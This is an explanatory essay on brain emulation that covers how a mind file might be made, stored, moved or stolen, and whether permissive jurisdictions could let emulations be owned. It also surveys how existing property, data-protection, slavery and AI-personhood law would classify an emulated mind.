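# Brain emulations and the most permissive jurisdiction: could the laxest country set the rules for everyone?

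## What a brain emulation is and why it matters where it runs

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one yet. If someone does, it could run on any powerful enough computer in any country. One country might treat emulations as free persons while another let companies own them, alter them and rent them out. Owners would then have a reason to run their emulations in the lax country and sell the work everywhere else, which might leave strict laws protecting only the few emulations that remained in strict countries.

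### Scanning, copying and running a mind

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides making an emulation into three stages. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living brain. After death, they preserve the brain chemically and cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick, which destroys it. They image the sections with an electron microscope, software traces each neuron and its synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another), and people correct the tracing. Finally, they build a computer model from this wiring map and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings.

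Emulating a brain does not require a theory of how people think. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994), who then called emulations "uploads", compared it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as he understands the language it is written in. The modeller needs a good enough account of each small part of the brain, the present state of every part, and the connections between them.

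Zanichelli and colleagues use the word "emulation" only for a model that produces the brain's behaviour through the same internal causes. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

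The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside, as a dispute over a fruit fly showed in 2026. In March a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and the chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more modest result, in which a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons steered the body through a handful of outputs, while separate controllers, already trained to imitate a fly's walk, moved the legs. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington then attached the wiring of a nematode worm to a virtual fly body and trained that to walk too. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon's head of engineering conceded that his fly was "not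 a full blown copy". Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* applies the test that matters most for law, which is whether a supposed upload carries the memories or synaptic strengths of an individual. A human model that failed this test would not be a copy of any particular person, though it might still have claims of its own.

A successful scan produces a mind file, the stored data from which an emulation can be started. Each running copy is called an instance and has its own experiences from the moment it starts, so two instances of one file begin identical and then diverge. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that this would raise odd legal questions, such as which copies to punish for a crime one of them committed. He also noted that anyone able to read out a brain's state could keep backups and transmit a person over an ordinary communication line.

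Whoever holds the file can do all this without asking. Mind theft is copying a mind file without the consent of the person it came from. Unlike a kidnapping victim, that person stays at home and may never find out. Hanson wrote that if pirates stole a single copy of someone, millions of copies might end up tortured into working as slaves "in various hidden corners", and that torturing an emulation need leave no physical evidence.

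No one has emulated a human being, or a mouse, or by the stricter definition even a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no team had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons of any animal at once, and that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre, in which people had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. Then, in June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord as one connected whole, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. In September the Janelia Research Campus and Google followed with a map of a male fly that includes more than 300 million connections, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. Even so, "we have not uploaded flies", wrote the neuroscience blogger Patrick Mineault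 (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*; the map shows how many connections there are between two neurons but not their exact strength and delay. Researchers were still mapping a larval zebrafish that September, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*. A mouse simulation described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* has nearly ten million cortical neurons, but its makers drew on databases of cell types and connections and did not copy any one mouse. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts emulations of insect-sized brains within the decade and names data, more than hardware, as the main obstacle. Maximilian Schons, who helped write the 2025 survey, expects the first human emulation "likely in the next few decades" in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

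### Free person or property

Suppose a firm wants the services of an emulated tax accountant. In a protecting state, whose law treats emulations as free persons, the firm has to hire her. She can bargain over pay, turn down the job or leave it. Nobody may own her, and altering her requires her consent.

A permissive host is a state or territory where people may lawfully own and modify emulations, or where no one stops them. There the firm can buy the accountant's mind file and start as many instances as its hardware can run. It can choose how fast they run and when they end, and try editing them to be less inclined to object. The law differs between the two countries even if the file is identical.

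The legislators of a permissive host may doubt that emulations feel anything, rather than being cruel. Hanson expected some people to have this doubt, but he also thought many would come to believe that something had feelings if it acted in every way as if it did. He also had a practical objection to treating emulations as property, which he called "especially unwise". He argued that groups that live and trade with everyone else seldom rebel, while slaves and other segregated classes have done so. A permissive host would be accepting the risk of rebellion in exchange for the business.

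How much business would move offshore depends partly on the cost of protection, which is the extra amount an employer pays per hour of work to use a free emulation instead of an owned one, before any costs of going offshore. This cost could be large or close to nothing. Hanson imagined copies who begin life with a loan for their own hardware and work to pay it off. If a state that protects emulations allowed such loans on harsh terms, hiring a free emulation would cost closer to what owning one does, but perhaps the free emulation would also be less clearly better off than an owned one.

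### Where a state's rules reach

A biological accountant and her work are usually in the same place, and the law of that place covers both. An emulated accountant might have been scanned in one country and be running in another, for an owner in a third and clients in a fourth. The country where the computer is has the most direct control over her, because its police can enter the building.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the place whose rules suit it best while still serving customers elsewhere. Shipowners do it when they register a ship in Panama even though it never carries Panamanian cargo. A race to the bottom happens when governments respond by loosening their rules in turn to avoid losing mobile business to each other. Arbitrage can go on for decades without starting a race if the states that lose business accept the loss or find a way to tax or block the goods and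 services that come back in.

They may also try to regulate the activity where it has gone. International law leaves states fairly free to make extraterritorial law, which applies to conduct outside their territory, but it limits where they can enforce it. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey arrested a French officer when the *Lotus* put in at Constantinople, and tried him under Turkish law. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1927 that Turkey had broken no rule by doing so, but also that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey could punish the officer because he had sailed into a Turkish port.

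A protecting state would be in much the same position. Its parliament could make it a crime to own an emulation anywhere, but its police could not enter a data centre in the permissive host to free one without the host's consent. They would have to wait for an owner, or an owner's money, to come within reach.

### Hanson's remark and the argument built on it

The argument first appears in two sentences of Hanson's 1994 essay. He expected voters to react badly to wage competition from "machine-people" with strange values, and governments to forbid uploading or restrict copying. Without a world government or strong multilateral agreements, he wrote, "uploads would eventually be developed in some country", and the ban would only have delayed the change. Even under a world government, people might upload and copy in secret, perhaps with the help of cryptography. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016)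 allows that strong global coordination could regulate copying, but thinks the surveillance it needs would be hard to manage.

Hanson was writing about bans on uploading, and the extension to ownership is not automatic. A ban on a technology aims at keeping it out of the world, so one defecting country defeats it. A law against owning emulations protects particular emulations, the ones within the state's reach, and it goes on protecting them whatever happens abroad. Slavery in one country does not enslave anyone in the next. To get from "some country will allow it" to "the laxest country sets the rules", one has to add claims about cost, trade and enforcement that Hanson's two sentences do not contain. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

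1. The mind file can move. Someone can get it from a protecting state into a permissive host, with or without the consent of the person it came from.
2. Some state permits people to own emulations, or fails to prevent it.
3. That state can run emulations at scale.
4. Owned emulations are cheaper than free ones, by more than the extra cost of running them offshore.
5. Owners can sell the work abroad, including in protecting states.
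6. Protecting states cannot stop it.

The first of these matters less if the permissive host has its own scanners and willing or desperate volunteers, because then no file has to cross a border. It is also less trivial than it sounds, since the raw images of one human brain would take up zettabytes. Hanson himself is sceptical of the fourth. He thinks emulation slavery is possible but expects low wages to remove most of the profit from it. The sixth overlaps with the first and the fifth, because a state that can keep mind files in, or keep the work of owned emulations out, has already stopped a good part of the trade.

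The argument needs one host that is lax, well equipped and hard to put pressure on. Six independent premises, each with a probability of 0.8, would all be true together about 26 per cent of the time, but these premises are not independent, and some make others less likely. A territory with no functioning government easily satisfies the second premise but will struggle with the third, because large data centres need reliable power and someone to guard them. A rich trading state could meet the third without difficulty, but it would have a great deal to lose if other countries closed their markets to it, which makes the sixth less likely.

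### Three meanings of "sets the global regime"

The claim that the most permissive jurisdiction "sets the global regime" could mean that someone, somewhere, owns emulations, that most emulations have owners, or that states that protect emulations give up and repeal their laws. Each of these readings needs stronger premises than the one before.

Someone could own emulations if a single file reached a computer that no police force willing to act could get to. This could happen regardless of costs or the export market, because a private owner may want an emulation for reasons other than profit. It would be weak evidence about who sets the law, since murder happens in every country without murderers setting the rules. Morally, though, it may be the gravest of the three possibilities, because a single stolen file could be copied into a great many victims.

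For owners to hold most emulations, the permissive host would need computing capacity comparable to that of the protecting states. The owners would need customers willing to pay for it, and enforcement would have to fail against an industry, which is much easier to find than one hidden machine. Whether owners hold most emulations also depends on whether one counts instances or the people who were scanned. If a permissive host ran a billion instances of one stolen mind while protecting states ran a hundred million instances of ten thousand different people, most instances would be slaves, but nearly everyone ever scanned would be free.

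Repeal also requires a political premise that is missing from the list of six. Legislators in protecting states would have to be worried enough about the competition to act, and would then have to respond by withdrawing protections from their own emulations (who might by then be voters) rather than by taxing or banning the imports or joining other states to put pressure on the host.

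## How a mind file moves: size, copying, theft and distance

How easily someone could get a mind file out of a protecting state depends first on the file's size. That size is still unknown because nobody knows how much of a brain's detail an emulation has to keep.

### How large the file is

In a 1994 worked example, Hanson assumed that running a brain at its ordinary speed takes 10¹⁵ instructions a second and 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes) of fast memory. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), gives a separate estimate for each level of detail, from models that lump neurons into groups to models that follow single molecules. The table lists their figures. A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, an exabyte 1,000 petabytes and a zettabyte 1,000 exabytes. The last two columns are the file size divided by the line speed.

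| What the model tracks | Storage | Arithmetic operations a second | Time at 1 terabit a second | Time at 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 50 terabytes | 10¹⁵ | 7 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Every neuron and connection | 8 petabytes | 10¹⁸ | 18 hours | 7 days |
| Electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10 petabytes | 10²² | 22 hours | 9 days |
| Chemicals of the cell's metabolism | 1 exabyte | 10²⁵ | 3 months | 2.5 years |
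| Proteins | 10 exabytes | 10²⁶ | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| States of protein complexes | 100 exabytes | 10²⁷ | 25 years | 250 years |
| Positions of protein complexes | 1 zettabyte | 10³⁰ | 250 years | 2,500 years |
| Single molecules | 310,000 zettabytes | 10⁴³ | 79 million years | 790 million years |

Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's storage estimates as ranging from 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits. The top figure looks like an error in the original. It is based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ compartments each and 14 bytes per compartment, which multiply to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14 petabytes. That would put the estimate next to the third row.

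The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a newer estimate, based on the brain's wiring. It assumes 170 trillion synapses and allows about 100 bits for each, enough to record which neurons the synapse joins and its strength, type and location. That gives roughly 2 petabytes, and the settings of the neurons themselves add less than 1 per cent. Its author did much of the arithmetic with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and calls the accounting rough. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a lower figure of 10¹⁵ bytes, with 10¹⁶ operations a second, but only as a unit for measuring the world's computing, and its author warns that these are not the requirements of an emulation.

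A mind file is easy to move if wiring and electrical state are enough, and very hard to move if it must also include the brain's chemistry. If an emulation needed the state of every protein complex in the brain, the file would be too large to steal over a network. Even then, the file sent could be much smaller than the running emulation. The 2026 essay argues that most differences between people lie in their wiring and that the rules by which neurons change are largely common to everyone. Every host could already have those rules as ordinary software. How much could be shared this way is uncertain, because drugs and small genetic differences alter personality, which suggests that some of the chemistry also varies from person to person.

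### By wire or by suitcase

At 1 terabit a second, Hanson's 10¹⁵ bits would take about 17 minutes to send, the newer estimate's 2 petabytes just under 5 hours, and 10 petabytes 22 hours. At 100 gigabits a second, the same transfers would take 2.8 hours, about 2 days, and 9 days. These times assume that each transfer uses the line's full capacity throughout.

Real customers often have much slower connections. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases*, describe four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 15 hard drives each. Their employer had rented about 300 servers in a Malaysian data centre to train an AI model on Nvidia chips that American rules keep out of China. The drives held 80 terabytes in total, which would take less than two hours to send at 100 gigabits a second. The engineers reckoned that sending the data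 over the internet could take months. Two months would imply a speed of about 120 megabits a second.

Hard disks that hold 30 terabytes are now on sale. Hanson's file would fit on five of them, which could be carried in a backpack. Sixty disks, packed into the engineers' four suitcases, would hold 1.8 petabytes, or most of one person's file on the 2026 estimate. Ten petabytes would need 334 disks, about a pallet load. A disk that writes 250 megabytes a second takes 33 hours to fill and about as long to empty. If all the disks work in parallel and the flight takes 12 hours, moving ten petabytes this way takes a little over three days, which is slower than a terabit line but faster than a 100-gigabit one.

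The year before, the engineers had carried the drives in one piece of luggage, but this time they split them up to avoid suspicion at customs. They went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. Afterwards, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025), Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with such chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, though it promised to help other governments monitor trade in goods that they control. The American restrictions applied to chips, and the company got around them by taking its data to the chips. An owner of emulations who faced a hostile law at home would be doing much the same thing by moving them abroad.

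None of this works for the raw scan. Asimov Press reports an estimate of 500 petabytes for the images of a single mouse brain. Images of a human brain would take up around a zettabyte, roughly half a million times the size of the finished 2-petabyte file, and would take 250 years to send over a terabit line. Anyone who wanted to do the scanning in a permissive host would do better to send the brain itself. A chemically preserved brain takes up a little over a litre and contains everything the images would show and more. Some people have had their bodies or heads frozen after death by companies in the hope of being revived. Hanson thought many of the first emulations might come from these cryonics patients if permission to dissect them were easier to get. A permissive host might grant that permission, and the preserved tissue would then be shipped there.

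### How exporting a file differs from exporting a person

If someone steals an accountant's mind file by copying it, she is still at her desk, so the police have no missing person to look for. They would have to start from a log of disk activity, which they might not be able to trust if the thief kept it. A border officer can ask a frightened passenger whether she is travelling of her own free will, but an encrypted mind file looks like any other encrypted data.

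A kidnapping ends when police free the victim, but the theft of a mind file is harder to undo. A court could order the holder to delete the file, and he could do so in front of witnesses while keeping a copy elsewhere. Nobody can prove that no copy exists. The file also doesn't age, so someone who starts it in thirty years gets the accountant as she was on the day of the theft, still able to learn but with outdated knowledge of tax law.

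A paused copy experiences nothing and so cannot complain, while a running copy can complain only through the channels her owner leaves open. If he dislikes what she says, he can stop her and start again from the file. In 1994, Hanson imagined people changing a copy's values quickly by combining crude methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, with the ability to rerun an experiment from the same starting point. If such methods worked, he wrote, "someone somewhere would likely use them", although he suspected that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary. An owner could also restart the same copy a hundred times, word his request differently each time, and keep the instance that agreed.

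### Mind theft and the defences against it

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives four reasons why emulations would fear mind theft: torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. Only slavery needs much computing power. A thief who wants the accountant's passwords or her clients' secrets might need to run only one instance for an afternoon. The lost investments matter to whoever paid for her training. In his 1994 essay, Hanson compared trained emulations to commercial software, which sells for far more than a copy costs to make because the seller, unlike a pirate, has to recover the cost of development.

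He named two defences in that essay. One was strong cryptography, without which he expected emulations to be wary of travelling as bits. The other was a physical body with a "skull" rigged to destroy its contents on command or if someone broke in.

Encryption protects a file while it is travelling or sitting on a disk. But a computer normally has to decrypt the emulation to run it, and whoever controls that computer can then read it. Some chips keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the processor. This would help against a dishonest technician, but the user still has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have broken several such designs. Computers can also work on data without ever decrypting it, but this would be far too slow for something as large as a brain. A thief can also keep a file that he cannot yet read, because the person in it will still be valuable to him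 if the key leaks in ten years or someone finds a flaw in the cipher.

The self-destructing skull protects against a burglar who gets to the hardware while the emulation is running. It doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere, and there would be many of those, because few people would live inside a device that can erase them unless they had a recent backup. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, and each copy could be stolen. The skull also has to let its occupant export her brain's state to make a backup or change bodies, and a thief with the right credentials can export it the same way. Whoever holds the destruct command can also kill her.

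Neither defence protects against people who obtained the file lawfully, since they don't need to break in. These include the clinic that did the scan, the firm that stores the backups, and an employer licensed to run ten instances who moves to a permissive host and runs ten thousand. The defences also don't help if a volunteer sells a file of himself to such a host and his instances then regret it.

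How much a leak matters depends on how many different people's emulations are needed to fill most jobs. Hanson suggested in 1994 that billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost every kind of job, and in the later book he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive families of copies. If so, a permissive host needs only a few good files. Suppose that each of the 1,000 best files has a one in a thousand chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one leaks that year is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

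### How well companies have contained AI model weights

The closest existing thing to a mind file is a large AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Weights are expensive to make but cheap to copy, and they are of little use without the hardware to run them.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The files totaled a little over 200 gigabytes, small enough to download overnight on a decent home connection. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that the French company Mistral had shared with some of its customers. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of one of those customers had leaked it.

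In both cases the company had already given the weights to outsiders. Firms that run their best models only on computers they control seem to have protected them better, though an unnoticed theft wouldn't appear in the public record. This suggests that mind files are more likely to leak through clinics, backup firms and licensed employers than through burglars.

Some AI developers publish their models' weights, so no one needs to steal them. Hanson expects some emulations to let anyone copy and run them too. One generous or reckless person could give a permissive host a workforce without anyone committing a crime in a protecting state. If that person later had a change of mind, neither they nor any instance started from the file could withdraw it.

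A mind file would be harder to steal over a network than LLaMA because of its size. At 2 petabytes, it would be about 10,000 times as large as the LLaMA download and would take more than six months to send at 1 gigabit a second. A data centre that capped its outgoing traffic at that rate would have about six months to notice the theft. The cap would not stop an employee from carrying the file out on drives in a suitcase, and it would give less protection if engineers learned to compress the file. Still, size may protect the first emulations better than any law.

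### How far away the work can be done

Once the file has arrived, its owner has to sell the emulation's work to customers who may be on the other side of the world, and signals take time to reach them. Hanson says emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality if the delay is shorter than their reaction time. By his estimate, those running at 1,000 times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to do this.

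Light covers 15 kilometres in 50 microseconds, so a remark and the start of a reply need at least 100 microseconds in transit. To someone thinking 1,000 times faster than a human, that feels like a tenth of a second. For other speeds, take half the distance that light travels in a tenth of a second and divide by the speed-up:

range = (300,000 km/s × 0.1 s) ÷ (2 × speed-up) = 15,000 km ÷ speed-up

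For an emulation running at human speed, the range is 15,000 kilometres, while the most distant places on Earth are about 20,000 kilometres apart. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which cuts the range to 10,000 kilometres, and indirect cable routes usually shorten it further. An emulated accountant in the Gulf could still talk to a client in London without either noticing a delay, and people put up with longer delays on international calls. At five times human speed the range in fibre is 2,000 kilometres, and at a million times it is 10 metres.

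These limits apply to a conversation between two fast minds, not to one between an emulated accountant and her human client. If she runs at 1,000 times his speed, his four-second sentence lasts over an hour for her, and a tenth of a second's delay on the line makes no practical difference to either of them. She would probably leave the call to an instance running at his speed, which would also be cheaper, since Hanson expects hardware costs to rise roughly in proportion to speed.

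Distance barely affects work that a client can send off and collect later. If the accountant, again running at 1,000 times human speed, spends what feels to her like an eight-hour day on a set of books, she finishes in 29 seconds. Sending the question 15,000 kilometres by fibre and the answer back adds 0.15 seconds, or half of one per cent. The delay becomes significant only at extreme speeds. At a million times human speed, the same job takes 0.03 seconds, and the signal's round trip takes five times as long.

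Programming, mathematics, accounts, translation, contract drafting and most design work would therefore suit a distant host. Hanson's early examples included writing novels, doing mathematics and practising contract law, and he expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. A permissive host could not easily supply nurses, plumbers or other workers who have to be physically present. An emulation could steer a robot from abroad, but surgery and driving leave little room for delay, and the customer's country could still control the robot even if it could not control the emulation. Trading on a stock exchange has to happen close to the exchange, because microseconds decide who gets the price.

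Work that fast emulations do together would be the hardest to move. If most of them run at about 1,000 times human speed, as Hanson expects, and crowd into a few dense cities to talk to one another, then an owned emulation two countries away is too far away to take part in their meetings. Her owner could get around this by running the whole team in the permissive host. Hanson expects whole teams to be copied together, and team members who all run in the same building can talk to one another at any speed and send only the finished product across the border. Distance would then protect jobs that involve constant contact with fast colleagues at home, and would hinder the rest only slightly.

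### One file and a million instances

The file has to cross a border only once. After that, the host can make as many copies as it likes over its own internal cables, but running them requires far more hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single human emulation of moderate detail would need a cluster close in scale to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips when they wrote. Their model leaves out the long-term changes by which a brain forms new memories. The largest attempt so far, in 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of real-time speed.

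*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) gives a more hopeful estimate of about 20,000 H100s per emulation, with memory as the main constraint. Even that may be too optimistic, because 20,000 H100s hold 1.6 petabytes of fast memory and the essay puts a brain's working state at 3 to 5 petabytes. The estimate therefore relies on compressing that state to roughly a third or a half of its size. The essay forecasts that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if they were used for nothing else. Running a million emulations would take 500 times that many chips.

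A thief can afford to store a stolen mind until chips improve. At the essay's price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing a 2-petabyte mind costs about $40,000 a month, the same as the essay's projected cost of running it for one hour.

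## How existing law would classify a mind file

No legislature seems to have passed a statute that protects an emulation, so nearly every state would be a permissive host by default, and the owner of the accountant's file could choose almost any of them. Kauppi (2021), in *The Use of “Uploaded Mind” Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent*, found only one instrument in Finnish law that regulates an uploaded mind directly, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He concluded that Finns could use uploads of themselves to make many kinds of contract, and that the law would treat such an upload like any other automated system. But he was considering an upload that acts for the living person it came from, so he did not address what happens when an upload refuses to work.

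If she did refuse, a judge would have to fit her into an existing legal category. *The Right to be Uploaded* (Muzyka, 2013) describes four candidates. She could be property, or something like human remains, which a family may keep but not desecrate. She could have a status like that of livestock, so her owner could put her to work but not harmfully alter her. She could also be a full person.

### Property, copyright and trade secrets

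Courts disagree about whether a computer file can be property. New Zealand's Supreme Court held in 2015 that it can, in the case of a bouncer who copied security footage and tried to sell it. In England, a 2025 act confirms that a digital thing may be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim against someone. The Law Commission, which proposed the change, doubted that ordinary files would qualify, since copying a file takes nothing away from whoever already has it.

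Copyright also fits a mind file poorly, because it protects what an author has created, and no author created the accountant's brain. A map of someone's synapses looks more like the listings in a telephone directory than like a novel. In 1991 the United States Supreme Court refused copyright in a directory's listings, however much work had gone into collecting them.

Trade secret law is a better match. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it that way. If a thief copies the file, the firm that held it can sue him, and in most rich countries the state can also prosecute him for breaking into the firm's computers. So existing law punishes many cases of mind theft, but it treats the firm as the victim, and a court might well order the thief to return the emulated accountant to the firm.

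The owner would also want rights in what the emulation produces. Two law professors, João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin, considered this in JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, using the television comedy *Upload*, in which a company hosts the minds of the dead and owns everything they make. They point out that a court in Shenzhen gave the technology company Tencent the rights in stories written by its Dreamwriter program. But the US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings, and in 2025 a federal appeals court held that an AI system cannot be an author. To claim US copyright in an emulated novelist's books, her owner would have to argue that a human being wrote them, and winning that argument could undermine his claim to own her. Copyright would matter much less to the owner of an emulated accountant, because few people would want to copy a client's tax return.

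Marinotti and Lubin also worry about how a company gets hold of the file. In the series, the dying hero accepts the terms of service while lying on a hospital trolley. They think California's courts would enforce such terms unless the results were grossly one-sided, and a court that didn't regard an upload as a person would not count its mistreatment as a harsh result.

### Data protection, neural data and tissue

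The GDPR lets people object to the use of data about them and demand its deletion, but only while they are alive. Member states may extend protection to the dead, and Denmark applies the rules for ten years after a death. The scanning methods now in prospect start from a preserved brain, so in many European countries the accountant's rights would end before her mind file existed. Her memories of clients and colleagues might still count as data about them, and the GDPR restricts the export of such data from the EU. A regulator could perhaps block the file's export to protect those people, even where the accountant's own rights had ended.

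Legislators have also begun to protect neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which makes brain-recording headsets, to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025.

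Colorado's and California's definitions cover information that comes from measuring the activity of someone's nervous system. These laws would cover the recordings that researchers make while the patient is alive, but probably not the microscope images that supply the wiring map, because a preserved brain has no activity. Their usual remedy, like the GDPR's, is deletion, which suits a senator who wants his recordings back but would end an emulation's life.

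A Tennessee law written with musicians in mind might be more useful. According to Orrick's *Tennessee*, the ELVIS Act of 2024 gives everyone a property right in their voice and likeness, and lets them sue anyone who distributes software made mainly to reproduce either without permission. A host that sold telephone calls with the accountant might have to pay damages, but one that sold only her finished tax returns would not.

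Rules on human tissue apply to the brain before it is scanned. England's Human Tissue Act of 2004 requires consent to keep and use a dead person's brain for research, but it covers only material containing human cells, so it would not cover the file. The American rules for federally funded research define a human subject as a living individual, so they mostly exclude work on a dead donor's brain. California's Supreme Court decided a comparable case in 1990, after doctors had turned cells from John Moore's spleen into a patented cell line. It held that Moore could sue them for hiding their commercial interest, but that he did not own the cells. If someone donated her brain for research and her emulation was later sold, she would have much the same complaint about consent, but someone else would have to bring it because she would be dead.

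### Whether the bans on slavery reach emulations

If the international bans on slavery already cover emulations, most of the permissive host countries would be breaking international law, whatever their own statutes allowed. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as "the status or condition of a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". According to the United Nations' *Slavery Convention*, a 1956 treaty and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court repeat this definition in substance. Article 8 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights adds that "no one shall be held in slavery". An owner who buys, sells, copies and edits an emulation is plainly exercising the powers of ownership, but it is unclear whether an emulation counts as a "person" under the Convention or is protected by Article 8.

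"Person" in the convention can't mean only someone whom national law recognises as a person, because the slaves its drafters had in mind were often property under local law, and a state could otherwise escape the ban by declaring its slaves to be things. The words "or condition" also extend the ban to people whom someone controls as an owner would, even where nobody can legally own anyone. Australia's High Court read the definition that way in 2008, in the case of a Melbourne brothel owner who had bought five women from Thailand. The meaning of a treaty's terms can also broaden over time. In 2009 the International Court of Justice read "commerce" in an 1858 treaty to include tourism, because states that use a general term in a treaty of unlimited duration should expect its meaning to change.

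However, everyone in 1926 took a person to be a human being. The covenant's preamble refers to the dignity of "the human person". Article 6 gives "every human being" a right to life, and the same paragraph says "no one" may be arbitrarily killed, which suggests that the drafters used the two expressions for the same group.

American courts have also refused to extend "person" to animals. In 2012 a federal judge dismissed a claim that SeaWorld was holding five orcas in slavery, because the constitutional ban covers only persons. In 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court rejected a petition to free five elephants from a zoo, and one of its judges wrote that the question "boils down to whether an elephant is a person", according to ABA Journal's *Animal Law*.

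The accountant has a better case than the elephants in one respect, because she could sign a contract, pay tax and stand trial. A New York court rejected a chimpanzee's case in 2014 on the ground that it could not bear legal duties. The accountant also remembers being a person whom the law recognised. But a judge who has no doubt that an elephant feels pain may doubt that software does, and this could matter more to him than her competence. The first court to hear such a case would probably refuse her, but a later one could decide otherwise without any change to the wording of the treaties.

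### American laws that deny personhood to AI

Without waiting for the courts, legislatures in at least nine American states have introduced or passed laws denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. The count comes from *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) by Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem. None of these measures has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. The table shows their status in mid-2026.

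| State | Position | Wording that matters | Would it cover an emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | No personhood for "artificial intelligence" or "inanimate objects" | Probably |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 | A general definition of "person", without the ban first proposed | Unclear |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | No court or legislature may recognise personhood in AI or "an inanimate object" | Probably |
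| Tennessee | In force since April 2026 | "Person" does not include "a software program" | Yes |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026, not yet law | No personhood for AI | Probably |
| Ohio | Pending | AI is "nonsentient" and can never be a person | Yes |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Pending | Utah's list, copied | Probably |

Tennessee's law is the easiest to apply. The original bill defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, according to LegiList's *SB 837*, but the Senate replaced this with a shorter text that only lists what a "person" is not. The list includes software programs, so the law excludes the accountant no matter how human she may be.

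Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would go further. It defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". Her lawyer could object that she actually thinks rather than simulates thinking, which is the distinction Zanichelli and colleagues draw between an emulation and a simulation. A court would probably not accept this, because the definition depends on what the software can do. The bill would make whoever controls her the "owner", give her earnings to the person responsible for running her, and bar her from managing a company. It would also require owners to keep control of any system that could affect human welfare, so an owner who set her free might be negligent.

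Utah's wording leaves more room for argument. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) lists eleven kinds of thing that may not be persons but does not define artificial intelligence. The accountant could argue that her intelligence is human and only the hardware is artificial. The list's last item, any other "member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being", covers organisms, and a file is not one. The law also does not require every person to be a human being, since it does not take personhood away from companies. But a judge could call her an inanimate object, or rely on the sponsor's statement to a Senate committee, quoted in Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), that the bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". The same arguments would arise in Idaho, whose law defines neither term.

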